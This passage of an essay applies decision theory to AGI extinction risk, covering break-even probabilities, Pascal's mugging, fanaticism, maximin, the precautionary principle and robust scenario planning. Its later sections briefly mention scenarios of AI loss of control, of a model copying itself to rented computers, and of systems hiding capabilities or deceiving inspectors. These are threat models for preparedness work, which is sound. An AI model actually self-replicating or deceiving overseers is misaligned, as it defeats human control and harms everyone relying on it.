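Suppose governments could remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AGI by spending $100 billion on research and inspections. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, *L* is $8,000 trillion. One per cent of that is $80 trillion, so the break-even probability is $100 billion ÷ $80 trillion, which is 0.125%, or 1 in 800.

People would have to pay only for the precaution, which costs $12.50 each if shared equally, and not the $8,000 trillion, which is roughly 70 times what the world produces in a year. At the break-even probability, the precaution lowers each person's chance of being killed by 1% of 1 in 800, or 1 in 80,000. Someone who would pay at most $12.50 for that reduction values her life at $1 million. American regulators use a figure about ten times higher, while many people in poor countries could not afford the $12.50.

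The answer is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Share of the risk removed | $100,000 per life | $1 million per life | $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125% | 0.0125% | 0.00125% |
| 1% | 1.25% | 0.125% | 0.0125% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| 0.01% | Never worth it | 12.5% | 1.25% |

If the precaution removes 1% of the risk, the break-even probability is 0.125%. The 2022 tournament's medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are both higher, so the typical member of either group should buy it. If it removes only 0.1% of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 1.25%, and only the typical AI expert should buy it. Nobody has measured either *p*, the probability of the catastrophe, or *r*, the share of the risk removed. Finding out whether a precaution works may do more to settle whether to buy it than another survey about *p*.

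A precaution can also create risk. If it adds a probability *q* of an equally bad catastrophe, it is worth buying only when

*p* > *C*/(*rL*) + *q*/*r*

Suppose the inspections require an international agency with sweeping powers, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that this leads to a catastrophe as bad as extinction. That raises the break-even probability from 0.125% to 0.225%, and a 1 in 10,000 chance would raise it to 1.125%. Such small chances matter because the inspections remove only a hundredth of the original risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, the restrictions would be a mistake even if they were free.

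### Counting people who don't exist yet

So far *L* includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. A *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives some idea of how many people that could be. It assumes a population of 11 billion who live for 80 years on average. With 12 trillion or more lives at stake, the break-even probability for the $100 billion precaution becomes minute:

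| How long humanity lasts | Lives | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only people alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 800 |
| 87,000 years, judging by natural risks | 12 trillion | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 million years, like a typical hominin species | 140 trillion | 1 in 14 million |
| 1 billion years, until the Earth is uninhabitable | 140,000 trillion | 1 in 14 billion |

If people settled other planets, the number of lives at stake could be far larger, and almost any probability above zero would be enough to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor object that by this logic existential risk should always be everyone's top priority. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief, because heaven is infinitely good.

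One objection to counting future people this way is that extinction doesn't harm those who never come to exist. A couple who decide against having children haven't wronged the children they would have had. We do have duties to people who will be born, such as not burying waste that will poison them, but after extinction no later people would exist to be wronged. An awkward consequence of this view is that if everyone alive happily agreed to be the last generation, there would be nothing to regret in the loss of all later ones.

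Economists often discount the future instead. At 1% a year, an endless future with 11 billion people alive at any time counts for about as much as 14 billion lives today, so including it less than triples *L*. But the same rate makes a death in a thousand years about 21,000 times less important than a death now, merely because of its date. Many philosophers find that arbitrary.

Someone can also count every future life equally and still doubt that there will be so many. Suppose humanity faces a one in six chance of extinction every century, which is Toby Ord's estimate for the next century. Humanity would then last about six more centuries on average, enough for some 80 billion lives. People who think every century is that dangerous have less reason to believe that an enormous future depends on surviving this one. To expect trillions of lives, they have to argue that the danger will fall.

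For someone who puts the risk at 1%, this dispute makes no difference to the $100 billion precaution, because the benefit to people already alive is enough to justify it. The dispute does matter when choosing between charities. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to a malaria charity saves 2.5 lives, while the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 10 billion. If only people alive today count, the AI donation saves 0.8 lives in expectation, fewer than the malaria donation. If 12 trillion future lives are at stake, it saves 1,200.

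### The dismal theorem

Expected loss can grow without limit even if nobody counts future generations, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In a simple example, disasters reduce people's consumption, and each halving of consumption does twice as much damage to their welfare as the one before (1 unit, then 2, then 4). The chance of at least one halving is 1%, at least two 0.5%, at least three 0.25%, and so on. The first halving adds 1% × 1 = 0.01 to the expected loss, the second adds 0.5% × 2 = 0.01, and each later one also adds 0.01. Because there is no limit to the number of possible halvings, the expected loss is infinite.

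If each further halving were four times less likely than the last, the total would come to only 0.02. The trouble comes from a *fat tail*, which means that extreme outcomes become improbable too slowly. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have little data. Even if outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, we don't know how wide it is, and averaging over all the widths that the data allow gives a distribution with much fatter tails. His *dismal theorem* is that, under standard assumptions about welfare, society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for a small but certain gain in the future. He took this as a warning that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on how bad we assume the very worst outcome to be, not as a recommendation to give up an unlimited amount.

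William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition makes extinction infinitely bad, which would imply that we should give up nearly everything we have to reduce the chance of an asteroid impact even slightly, and nobody behaves that way. If the worst outcome is only finitely bad, the expected loss is finite too.

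Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but doesn't fully answer Weitzman's warning. The expected loss in the example is 0.1 if the harm stops growing after ten halvings and 0.2 if it stops after twenty. An economist couldn't determine which cutoff to use from data on ordinary years.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money than it holds. Pascal sensibly refuses. He says there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring back 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would bring 20,000.

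The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep his word. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he gives up only one. Pascal values every happy day equally and maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

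The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version of the story, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. The story involves no infinite values, which makes it harder to dismiss than Pascal's wager.

Pascal could have answered the second offer as he answered the first, by lowering his credence as the promise grew. If he halved it each time the mugger doubled the offer, the offer's expected value would stay the same. He could also say that he has no more reason to expect a magical reward for giving up the wallet than for keeping it. Both are good replies to the mugger, but they don't solve the problem for expected value in general, because a person's evidence might slightly favour one side, and her credence may not always fall as fast as the stakes rise.

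### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a story that reaches a tiny probability through a series of trades, so nobody has to believe in anything so unlikely at the outset. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², which also seems good. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

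Each trade multiplied the prize by ten and cut its probability by only 0.1%, yet together they exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any sure benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This is nearly the same as *fanaticism*, the more common name.
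- **Timidity.** Sometimes a tiny drop in the probability of a prize is too high a price for any increase in its size, however vast.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the story. If you aren't timid, you always accept some trade that slightly lowers the probability, and enough of these trades will bring it as close to zero as the devil likes. If your preferences are transitive, the last ticket must then be better than the first. If you give up transitivity, you can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But you would then pay the devil to take you back to the start, where you would want to accept his first offer again.

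In the version for harms, someone reckless would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, less plausible here, because an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem to become less bad when there are many other such years.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option. Its example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research with a minuscule chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance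 was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one. These results suggest that people habitually neglect small probabilities, although the mistake of ignoring a 1% chance doesn't prove that it is also wrong to ignore a chance of one in a trillion.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to a dilemma. Suppose Nora thinks that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. He would ask her to compare the same chance with saving one life for certain. If she says that the chance is better when the prize is large enough, he can multiply both the prize and the number of lives by 1,000. She then has to reverse her answer, even though the options have kept their proportions.

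If Nora says instead that no prize at odds of one in a trillion would beat even the smallest sure benefit, then at some point between those odds and certainty, a tiny increase in probability must outweigh any increase in the prize. She might have to prefer a 10.0001% chance of curing one headache to a 10% chance of saving everybody. She can accept the first alternative and say that 1,000 lives are enough to make gambling unattractive. Wilkinson thinks this is incoherent if every life has equal value.

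Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, sets out a more surprising argument. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain (Safe) or take a 2% chance of creating 99 (Risky). Meanwhile, a distant planet that you can't affect will have somewhere from 0 to 98 happy lives. There is a 2% chance that it will have none, which happens exactly when Risky would pay off, and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. Adding the two places together gives:

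| Happy lives in total | Chance with Safe | Chance with Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

Anyone who prefers more happy lives to fewer should choose Risky, whatever their attitude to risk. If a planet you can't affect should make no difference to your choice, Risky must also be better when the planet isn't there. The same argument works for a one-in-a-trillion chance of slightly more than a trillion lives. To reject it, you have to let your decision depend on things you can't affect. Wilkinson similarly argues that how happy the ancient Egyptians were shouldn't affect what we do now.

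But fanaticism has problems too. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, then creates two happy lives if that took one toss, four if it took two, eight if it took three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, but every actual result is finite. A fanatic who has just played would therefore pay $100 to swap her result for another game, however well she did. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 beforehand to make the swap impossible, though she could have kept her result for free by refusing both offers. Kosonen also shows that the principle about distant places leads to a contradiction for some games of this kind. A narrower version, limited to places where outcomes are independent of outcomes here, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism.

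Kosonen considers the debate unresolved, and it isn't clear that lessons from infinite games apply to finite ones. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, suggests setting the theory aside when it leads to paradox, since people managed without it for most of history. This advice is appealing at the devil's fifty-thousandth offer, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a 1 in 1.2 million chance of losing 12 trillion lives is a case where the theory fails.

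### Putting a cap on value

One way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. If saving a life for certain is worth a ten-billionth of the best possible outcome, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of anything is worth less than that, so an expected-value maximizer would refuse the mugger. A cap on badness would also limit the effect of counting future generations. If the death of everyone alive were already close to the worst possible loss, 12 trillion descendants never being born could add little to it.

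However, with a cap, the value of what we do depends on how much good already exists. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the universe were near the cap because of wonderful events in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

When a theory adds up the value of people's lives, a cap can also lead it to favour options that are bad for the people affected (Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). Suppose there are two planets in danger and we have two options. In the first, a coin toss decides whether we save both planets or neither. In the second, it decides which planet we save, and the survivors have slightly worse lives. Everyone has a 50% chance of rescue either way, so they would all prefer the first option, where survivors live better. But if saving one planet already brings us near the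 cap, saving both adds little value, and the theory favours the second option because it guarantees that one planet survives.

Someone also has to choose the cap. A low cap makes real disasters seem unimportant, and a very high one still allows gambles that look fanatical.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The other popular response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which most such men ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends ignoring such possibilities whatever is at stake, and leaves the exact cut-off to personal judgment, within reason. He argues that a person lives only once, and too briefly for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies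 that this argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because countless people make moral choices and their long shots can average out across all of them.

Where to put the cut-off is the smaller problem, since any rule of thumb has a somewhat arbitrary boundary. A worse one is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. A 1% chance of extinction this century is far above Buffon's cut-off, but divided evenly among the century's days, it is about 1 in 3.7 million a day. Someone who ignored each day's risk would ignore the whole 1%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who use a cut-off are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below it. They are also indifferent to how bad the ignored outcome would be.

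Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, *tail discounting*, although they don't endorse it. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice at each end, such as the worst and best 1 in 10,000, except to break ties. Splitting the century into days no longer makes a difference, because all the extinction scenarios are together in the ranking. Kosonen argues that this rule wouldn't ignore extinction, even if it were very unlikely, if there were a reasonable chance of something worse, such as a future with more suffering than happiness, because extinction would then not be at the very end of the ranking.

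Small probabilities also add up. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and we have 100,000 cheap interceptors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. By Buffon's rule, no single launch is worth considering, but if we launch them all and their chances are independent, we have a 99% chance of survival. Dangers add up in the same way. If companies deployed powerful systems 10,000 times and ignored a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe each time, there would be a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe.

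### Where the objection applies

People sometimes dismiss worries about AGI as a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is fair if the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion. An argument that multiplies so small a probability by an enormous future should make us suspicious, even if philosophers can't agree on what is wrong with it. But ordinary reasoning about risk is enough to justify taking a 0.4% or a 5% chance of death seriously. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

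The comparison with Pascal therefore can't settle how large the risk is. A sceptic who makes it must first show that the probability is tiny, and doing so would already win her most of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this. They say that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would imply drastic policies, such as stopping AI development, but they object that no sound method supports the 1% estimate.

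The 1% may be just as made up as Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion, as a sceptic might argue. This is a criticism of the estimate, and the person who made it can answer with evidence. A rule for ignoring small probabilities would not help the sceptic, because 1% is far above any cut-off that defenders of such rules propose.

The objection is stronger when applied to what a single person or project can achieve. The risk may be 5% while the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is one in billions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks one of Pascal's descendants to buy him a pint, and the argument relies on realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's future. If such small chances were given full weight, someone could argue for almost any request by claiming that the fate of humanity depended on it.

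Even a large project may have only a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Kosonen conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's. The $100 billion precaution breaks even if it lowers the chance by just 1 in 80,000, which Buffon would also ignore.

This seems too strict when we consider the people the precaution protects. A car safety device that lowered everyone's chance of death by 1 in 80,000 would save about 100,000 of the world's eight billion people, and few would call that a Pascalian gamble. The precaution gives each person the same protection for the same $12.50, but it saves everybody or, much more often, nobody. Someone who would buy the device but not the precaution needs to explain why deaths matter less when they happen together.

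The EA Forum article compares work on such risks to voting, which few people consider a mugging even though one vote rarely decides an election. Kosonen similarly suggests asking whether everyone's efforts *together* have a reasonable chance of success. A reader of the *Summary* objected that a donor controls only her own money, so if she cares only about consequences, she should judge her gift by the difference it makes. Someone who maximises expected value agrees with the reader and may give anyway, because a one-in-billions chance of saving billions of people still counts. A donor who ignores tiny probabilities needs another reason to give, such as a duty to do her share. A government spending $100 billion is in a different position because it can decide for millions of contributors at once.

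## Decision rules that need no agreed probability

A government deciding whether to spend that $100 billion needs a probability to compare with the break-even point. If its advisers' estimates of the danger range from 0.01% to 50%, they will disagree about whether the money is well spent. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without an agreed probability, but the rules can lead to different choices, and each has awkward consequences.

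In this example, a government with authority over the whole world can let companies build AGI as fast as they like, slow them down, or halt the work. AGI will turn out to be either dangerous or benign. The payoffs below are in made-up units, with zero standing for life as it is now. Slowing down gives up a fifth of the benefits of a benign AGI and prevents more than half of the harm from a dangerous one. Enforcing a halt lowers the payoff by 10, and if AGI is dangerous, the risk that somebody builds it in secret lowers it by another 20.

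| Option | Payoff if dangerous | Payoff if benign | Regret if dangerous | Regret if benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Slow down | −40 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Halt | −30 | −10 | 0 | 110 |

An option's *regret* is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. If AGI is dangerous, halting is the best option, with a payoff of −30, so proceeding, with a payoff of −100, has a regret of 70.

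### Four rules on one table

Under *maximin*, the government picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −100, −40 and −30, so it halts. The government doesn't need to know how likely the worst case is, which is the rule's attraction but also its main fault. Compared with slowing down, halting gives up 90 units if AGI is benign to save 10 if it is dangerous, and maximin still recommends halting if the chance of danger is one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit her. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, also calls maximin decisions "often too conservative".

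Leonid Hurwicz's rule also counts the best payoff. The government picks a weight α between 0 and 1 to express its optimism, and scores each option as

α × (best payoff) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff)

Proceeding scores 200α − 100, slowing down 120α − 40, and halting 20α − 30. The government therefore halts if α is below 0.1, slows down if it is between 0.1 and 0.75, and proceeds if it is above 0.75. Every option in this table does best if AGI is benign, so a government with an α of 0.8 chooses exactly as if it thought AGI had an 80% chance of being benign, even though α is meant to describe the government's temperament, not AGI. Advisers who can't agree on a probability may find it no easier to agree on α.

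Under *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed, the government finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option with the smallest one. The largest regrets are 70 for proceeding, 20 for slowing down and 110 for halting, so it slows down. The rule is less pessimistic than maximin because a missed benefit counts as much as a loss of the same size.

However, the choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose a minister suggests a sprint to AGI with no safety tests, with a payoff of −300 if AGI is dangerous and 190 if it is benign. The sprint's largest regret is 270, so the government rejects it. But 190 is now the best payoff available if AGI is benign, which raises the largest regret of slowing down to 110 and that of proceeding to 90. The government therefore switches from slowing down to proceeding.

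Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed *maxmin expected utility* for people whose credences cover a range. The government works out each option's expected value at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range is a single number, and maximin if the range runs from 0 to 100%. It also explains the popular bets on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red but zero for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" but 1/3 for "red or yellow".

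For the parliament whose members put the danger at 1% or 9%, every option has its lowest expected value at 9%, because every option does worse when danger is more likely. Those values are 82 for proceeding, 69.2 for slowing down and −11.8 for halting, so the parliament proceeds. The weakness of this rule is that the most pessimistic probability determines the decision. If one new member persuaded the others to extend the range to 95%, the parliament would halt, even if everybody else still believed 1% or 9%.

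For comparison, someone who maximises expected value proceeds only if the chance of danger is below 25% and halts only if it is above 90%.

### A bigger disaster and a missed rescue

The table treats the worst outcome of proceeding as no bigger than the best. Many people would say that extinction is far worse. If the −100 is changed to −10,000, a government using maximin still halts and one using minimax regret still slows down, because both had already rejected proceeding. By expected value, though, proceeding is now best only if the chance of danger is below about 0.2%, which is lower than the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

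Rules that give the same answer to people who disagree about how bad extinction is are useful. But maximin would reject proceeding even if it risked a loss of only 41 instead of everyone's death. Minimax regret takes the size of losses and benefits into account, so a large enough benefit from proceeding can outweigh even the loss of 10,000.

Suppose the worst payoff for proceeding is −100 again, and a pandemic is coming that only advanced AI could stop. If AGI is benign, halting now has a payoff of −150, because it leaves no way to stop the pandemic. The worst payoffs are then −100 for proceeding, −40 for slowing down and −150 for halting, so a government using maximin slows down.

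| Rule | Original payoffs | Proceeding risks −10,000 | Halting risks −150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Halt | Slow down |
| Minimax regret | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |
| Hurwicz | Proceed if α is above 0.75 | Proceed if α is above 0.998 | Proceed if α is above 0.75 |
| Maxmin expected utility, danger 1–9% | Proceed | Slow down | Proceed |
| Expected value | Proceed if danger is below 25% | Proceed if danger is below 0.2% | Proceed if danger is below 25% |

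Suppose someone then points out that a slowed-down AGI might also arrive too late for the pandemic, which makes the worst payoff of slowing down −120. Maximin now favours proceeding, whose worst payoff is −100. The government has gone from halting to full speed just by thinking of more things that could go wrong, without learning anything about AGI.

### The precautionary principle

The same difficulty affects the precautionary principle, which Bengio and colleagues invoked for AI. The best known of its many versions is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against them.

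This is a weak form of the principle, since it only rules out one excuse for inaction. Under it, a politician couldn't reject AGI safety rules merely because nobody has proved that AGI is dangerous, and few people would disagree with that. But she could adopt only *cost-effective* measures, and to identify them she would still have to weigh their costs against the danger.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle go further. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature held that an activity should not go ahead when people don't fully understand its potential harms. Other versions require serious measures whenever nobody can rule out serious harm, or make the people who want to do something new prove that it is safe. Any of these rules would probably stop AGI.

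The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid too much. If a regulator withholds a new drug because it might have unknown side effects, patients may die without it, so the principle seems to forbid both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. A worldwide ban on AGI also has potential harms that nobody fully understands. In the original table, a rule against any option that might lose 30 or more would forbid proceeding, slowing down and halting.

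Maximin avoids this trap because it compares the options and always leaves at least one available. But as the pandemic showed, the option it selects depends on which disasters people include in the table, and an opponent of any precaution can always invent a disaster that the precaution might cause.

The usual reply is to exclude invented scenarios. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle seem to agree that it should apply only to realistic possibilities. This excludes absurd cases such as a moon made of cheese, but it helps less with AGI, because the two sides disagree about which scenarios are far-fetched. One side considers an AI takeover science fiction, and the other may say the same of a pandemic that only AGI could stop. To draw the line, they need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario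 is, which they had hoped to do without.

Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

### Gardiner's conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin for decisions that meet three conditions. He borrowed these from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue about justice. First, the people deciding must lack reliable probabilities. This excludes crossing the street, since we know roughly how often cars hit people. Second, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the options they reject must have worst cases they could not accept. Gardiner also required the outcomes to be realistic.

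AGI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities because the estimates are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized these estimates to argue against restricting AI, but their criticism also helps support the claim that AGI meets one of the conditions for strict precaution. Unreliable estimates can still be informative, though. If every member of parliament is sure that the danger lies between 1% and 9%, maxmin expected utility would take that range into account, while maximin would ignore it.

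*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: pessimism about unknown probabilities and a policy of giving more weight to worse outcomes. Good evidence that AGI has only a 1% chance of being dangerous should reassure someone who is pessimistic about unknown probabilities, but someone who gives more weight to worse outcomes might still refuse the gamble, much as a person with modest savings might refuse a fair bet on her house. Gardiner's condition about probabilities matters only for the first reason.

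The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy in the case of AGI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials plan, says AI could speed up scientific breakthroughs in health and energy but also cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". A person dying of a disease that AI might cure has a lot to gain above the minimum. So does someone living on two dollars a day, if AI would make her country rich. In the table, halting guarantees −30, and it would be odd to say that nobody should care about the difference between −30 and 80.

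The condition is easier to meet if the choice is between proceeding and slowing down. A government that slows down gets 80 if AGI is benign, so it gives up only 20 by not proceeding. People who are content to get most of the benefits a few years later might reasonably care little about those 20, though the dying patient would not. Gardiner's conditions therefore support slowing down more than halting, if the payoffs are about right.

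The remaining condition concerns worst cases, and proceeding meets it because nearly everybody finds human extinction unacceptable. But maximin helps only if some other option has a worst case that people can accept. A ban might require a world government that a few people then control permanently. Slowing down might only postpone the catastrophe, in which case its payoff if AGI is dangerous should be close to −100, not −40. Someone who believes both of these things faces an unacceptable worst case whatever she does, so Gardiner's argument gives her little help.

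The condition also looks different to a single company whose rivals would build a dangerous AGI anyway. Halting alone doesn't save the company's staff from the −100, so its worst case is the same whether it halts or proceeds. Maximin therefore gives it no reason to stop unless an agreement also binds its rivals.

*There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our sense of precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. A ship's captain might slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep well away from rocks, all without first agreeing with her officers on the probability of a wreck. She also changes course when the lookout shouts, whereas the government in the table chooses once and can't react to anything it learns.

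### Testing policies against many futures

*Robust decision-making* is a more systematic version of the captain's way of planning. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed it after arguments in the 1980s about how to use detailed computer models of war that couldn't predict wars. They ran a model thousands of times with different assumptions to see which plans still worked, instead of using it to predict the most likely future. The method doesn't need an agreed probability for each future, but people can include several competing sets of probabilities.

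In an early study that illustrates this approach, Robalino and Lempert (2000) examined whether a government trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidise clean technology.

They began by listing the policies: a tax, a subsidy, both, or neither. The policies could adapt. For example, the government would cut the tax in a recession and end the subsidy once the technology had caught on or clearly failed. Next they built a model of how businesses choose between sources of energy. It had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology would get cheaper and how much damage climate change would do. A computer searched for combinations of inputs that were as different from each other as possible but still reproduced the previous 50 years of economic history. This gave them 1,611 futures, in which mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor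 of ten.

They then ran every policy in every future. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone both did consistently worse than the tax alone and the combination. To compare those last two, they looked for what the failures had in common. The tax alone did best where clean technology spread easily and climate change did little damage. The combination did best in almost all other futures, and was only slightly worse where it lost. They then ran a computer search for more futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

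In a full analysis, people use a policy's failures to redesign it and then test it again. Analysts testing a plan to slow down AGI might find that it fails mostly in futures where one large country carries on at full speed. They could add inspections of data centres, together with an agreed response if the inspectors find a breach, and run the new plan through the same futures. If it still failed when a country could hide its data centres, politicians could discuss the plan by judging how easy data centres are to hide, without needing a probability of doom.

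This reverses the usual order of debate, in which people try to agree about the future before they discuss what to do. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair the broken conversation between experts, politicians and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly advises governments to use forecasts to build a range of scenarios, including some in which AGI arrives soon, rather than plan around a single best guess. It adds that tools prepared for a difficult future often prove useful in an easier one.

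### Uses on AI policy

People have applied parts of this method to AI, mostly without the computer models. The Government Office for Science describes five possible worlds in 2030, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. It gives no probabilities and leaves out British government action so that officials can test their own policies against each world. Officials have used an earlier set of scenarios in the same way.

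For *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, evaluators judged how well more than 40 policy ideas would do in five futures, including a plateau in AI progress, an arms race between the United States and China, and a takeoff in which AI systems improve themselves. They kept 20, also taking into account how urgent and politically feasible each idea was. The 20 include research on AI safety, better cyber defence, hiring AI experts into government, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement.

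Most of these would help a government act later, and none settles whether to slow down or halt AGI. That is partly because of the method, since a halt would be a serious mistake in some futures and so can't do well in all of them. CFG also says it favoured politically feasible ideas. And a policy is robust only for a particular goal. CFG wanted to strengthen Europe's position, so its list includes more computing infrastructure, which someone who mainly fears a race to AGI might consider dangerous in several of the same futures.

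Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it and have the legal power to shut the computers down. They collected 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They listed 65 abilities a government might need and rated 13 of them.

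Most of the decision rules tried on the same ratings placed the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries near the top. A government could therefore start on these before settling how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the outcome of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, so a government with 11 of them might still fail.

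These are pilot results, and Mengesha and colleagues treat them as tentative. They did the ratings themselves, at most two for each ability in each scenario. Nobody yet knows whether a large panel of experts would agree.

RAND has also run crisis exercises, in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry spend two hours responding to an imaginary AGI emergency. Girven reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios. Such exercises can reveal that participants don't know who is in charge, but 52 sessions are far fewer than the thousands of runs used in computer modeling. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying that kind of modeling to AI and reports no known use of it in AI governance.

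### Futures missing from the list

A policy that works in all 1,000 futures it was tested against may still fail, because the future that arrives may not be one of them. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, the preparations were ineffective against Covid-19 because they didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without having symptoms.

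Computers can search for futures that analysts have missed, as they did in the climate study, but only among those that the model can produce. Robalino and Lempert could require their model to match 50 years of data, but no model of AGI can pass a similar test. If such a model excludes the possibility that AI systems hide what they can do, a computer could generate a million futures without producing one in which a system deceives its inspectors. Kaplan and Garrick included a line for "other" scenarios in their list of risks, but nobody can simulate how a policy would perform in a scenario that hasn't been specified.

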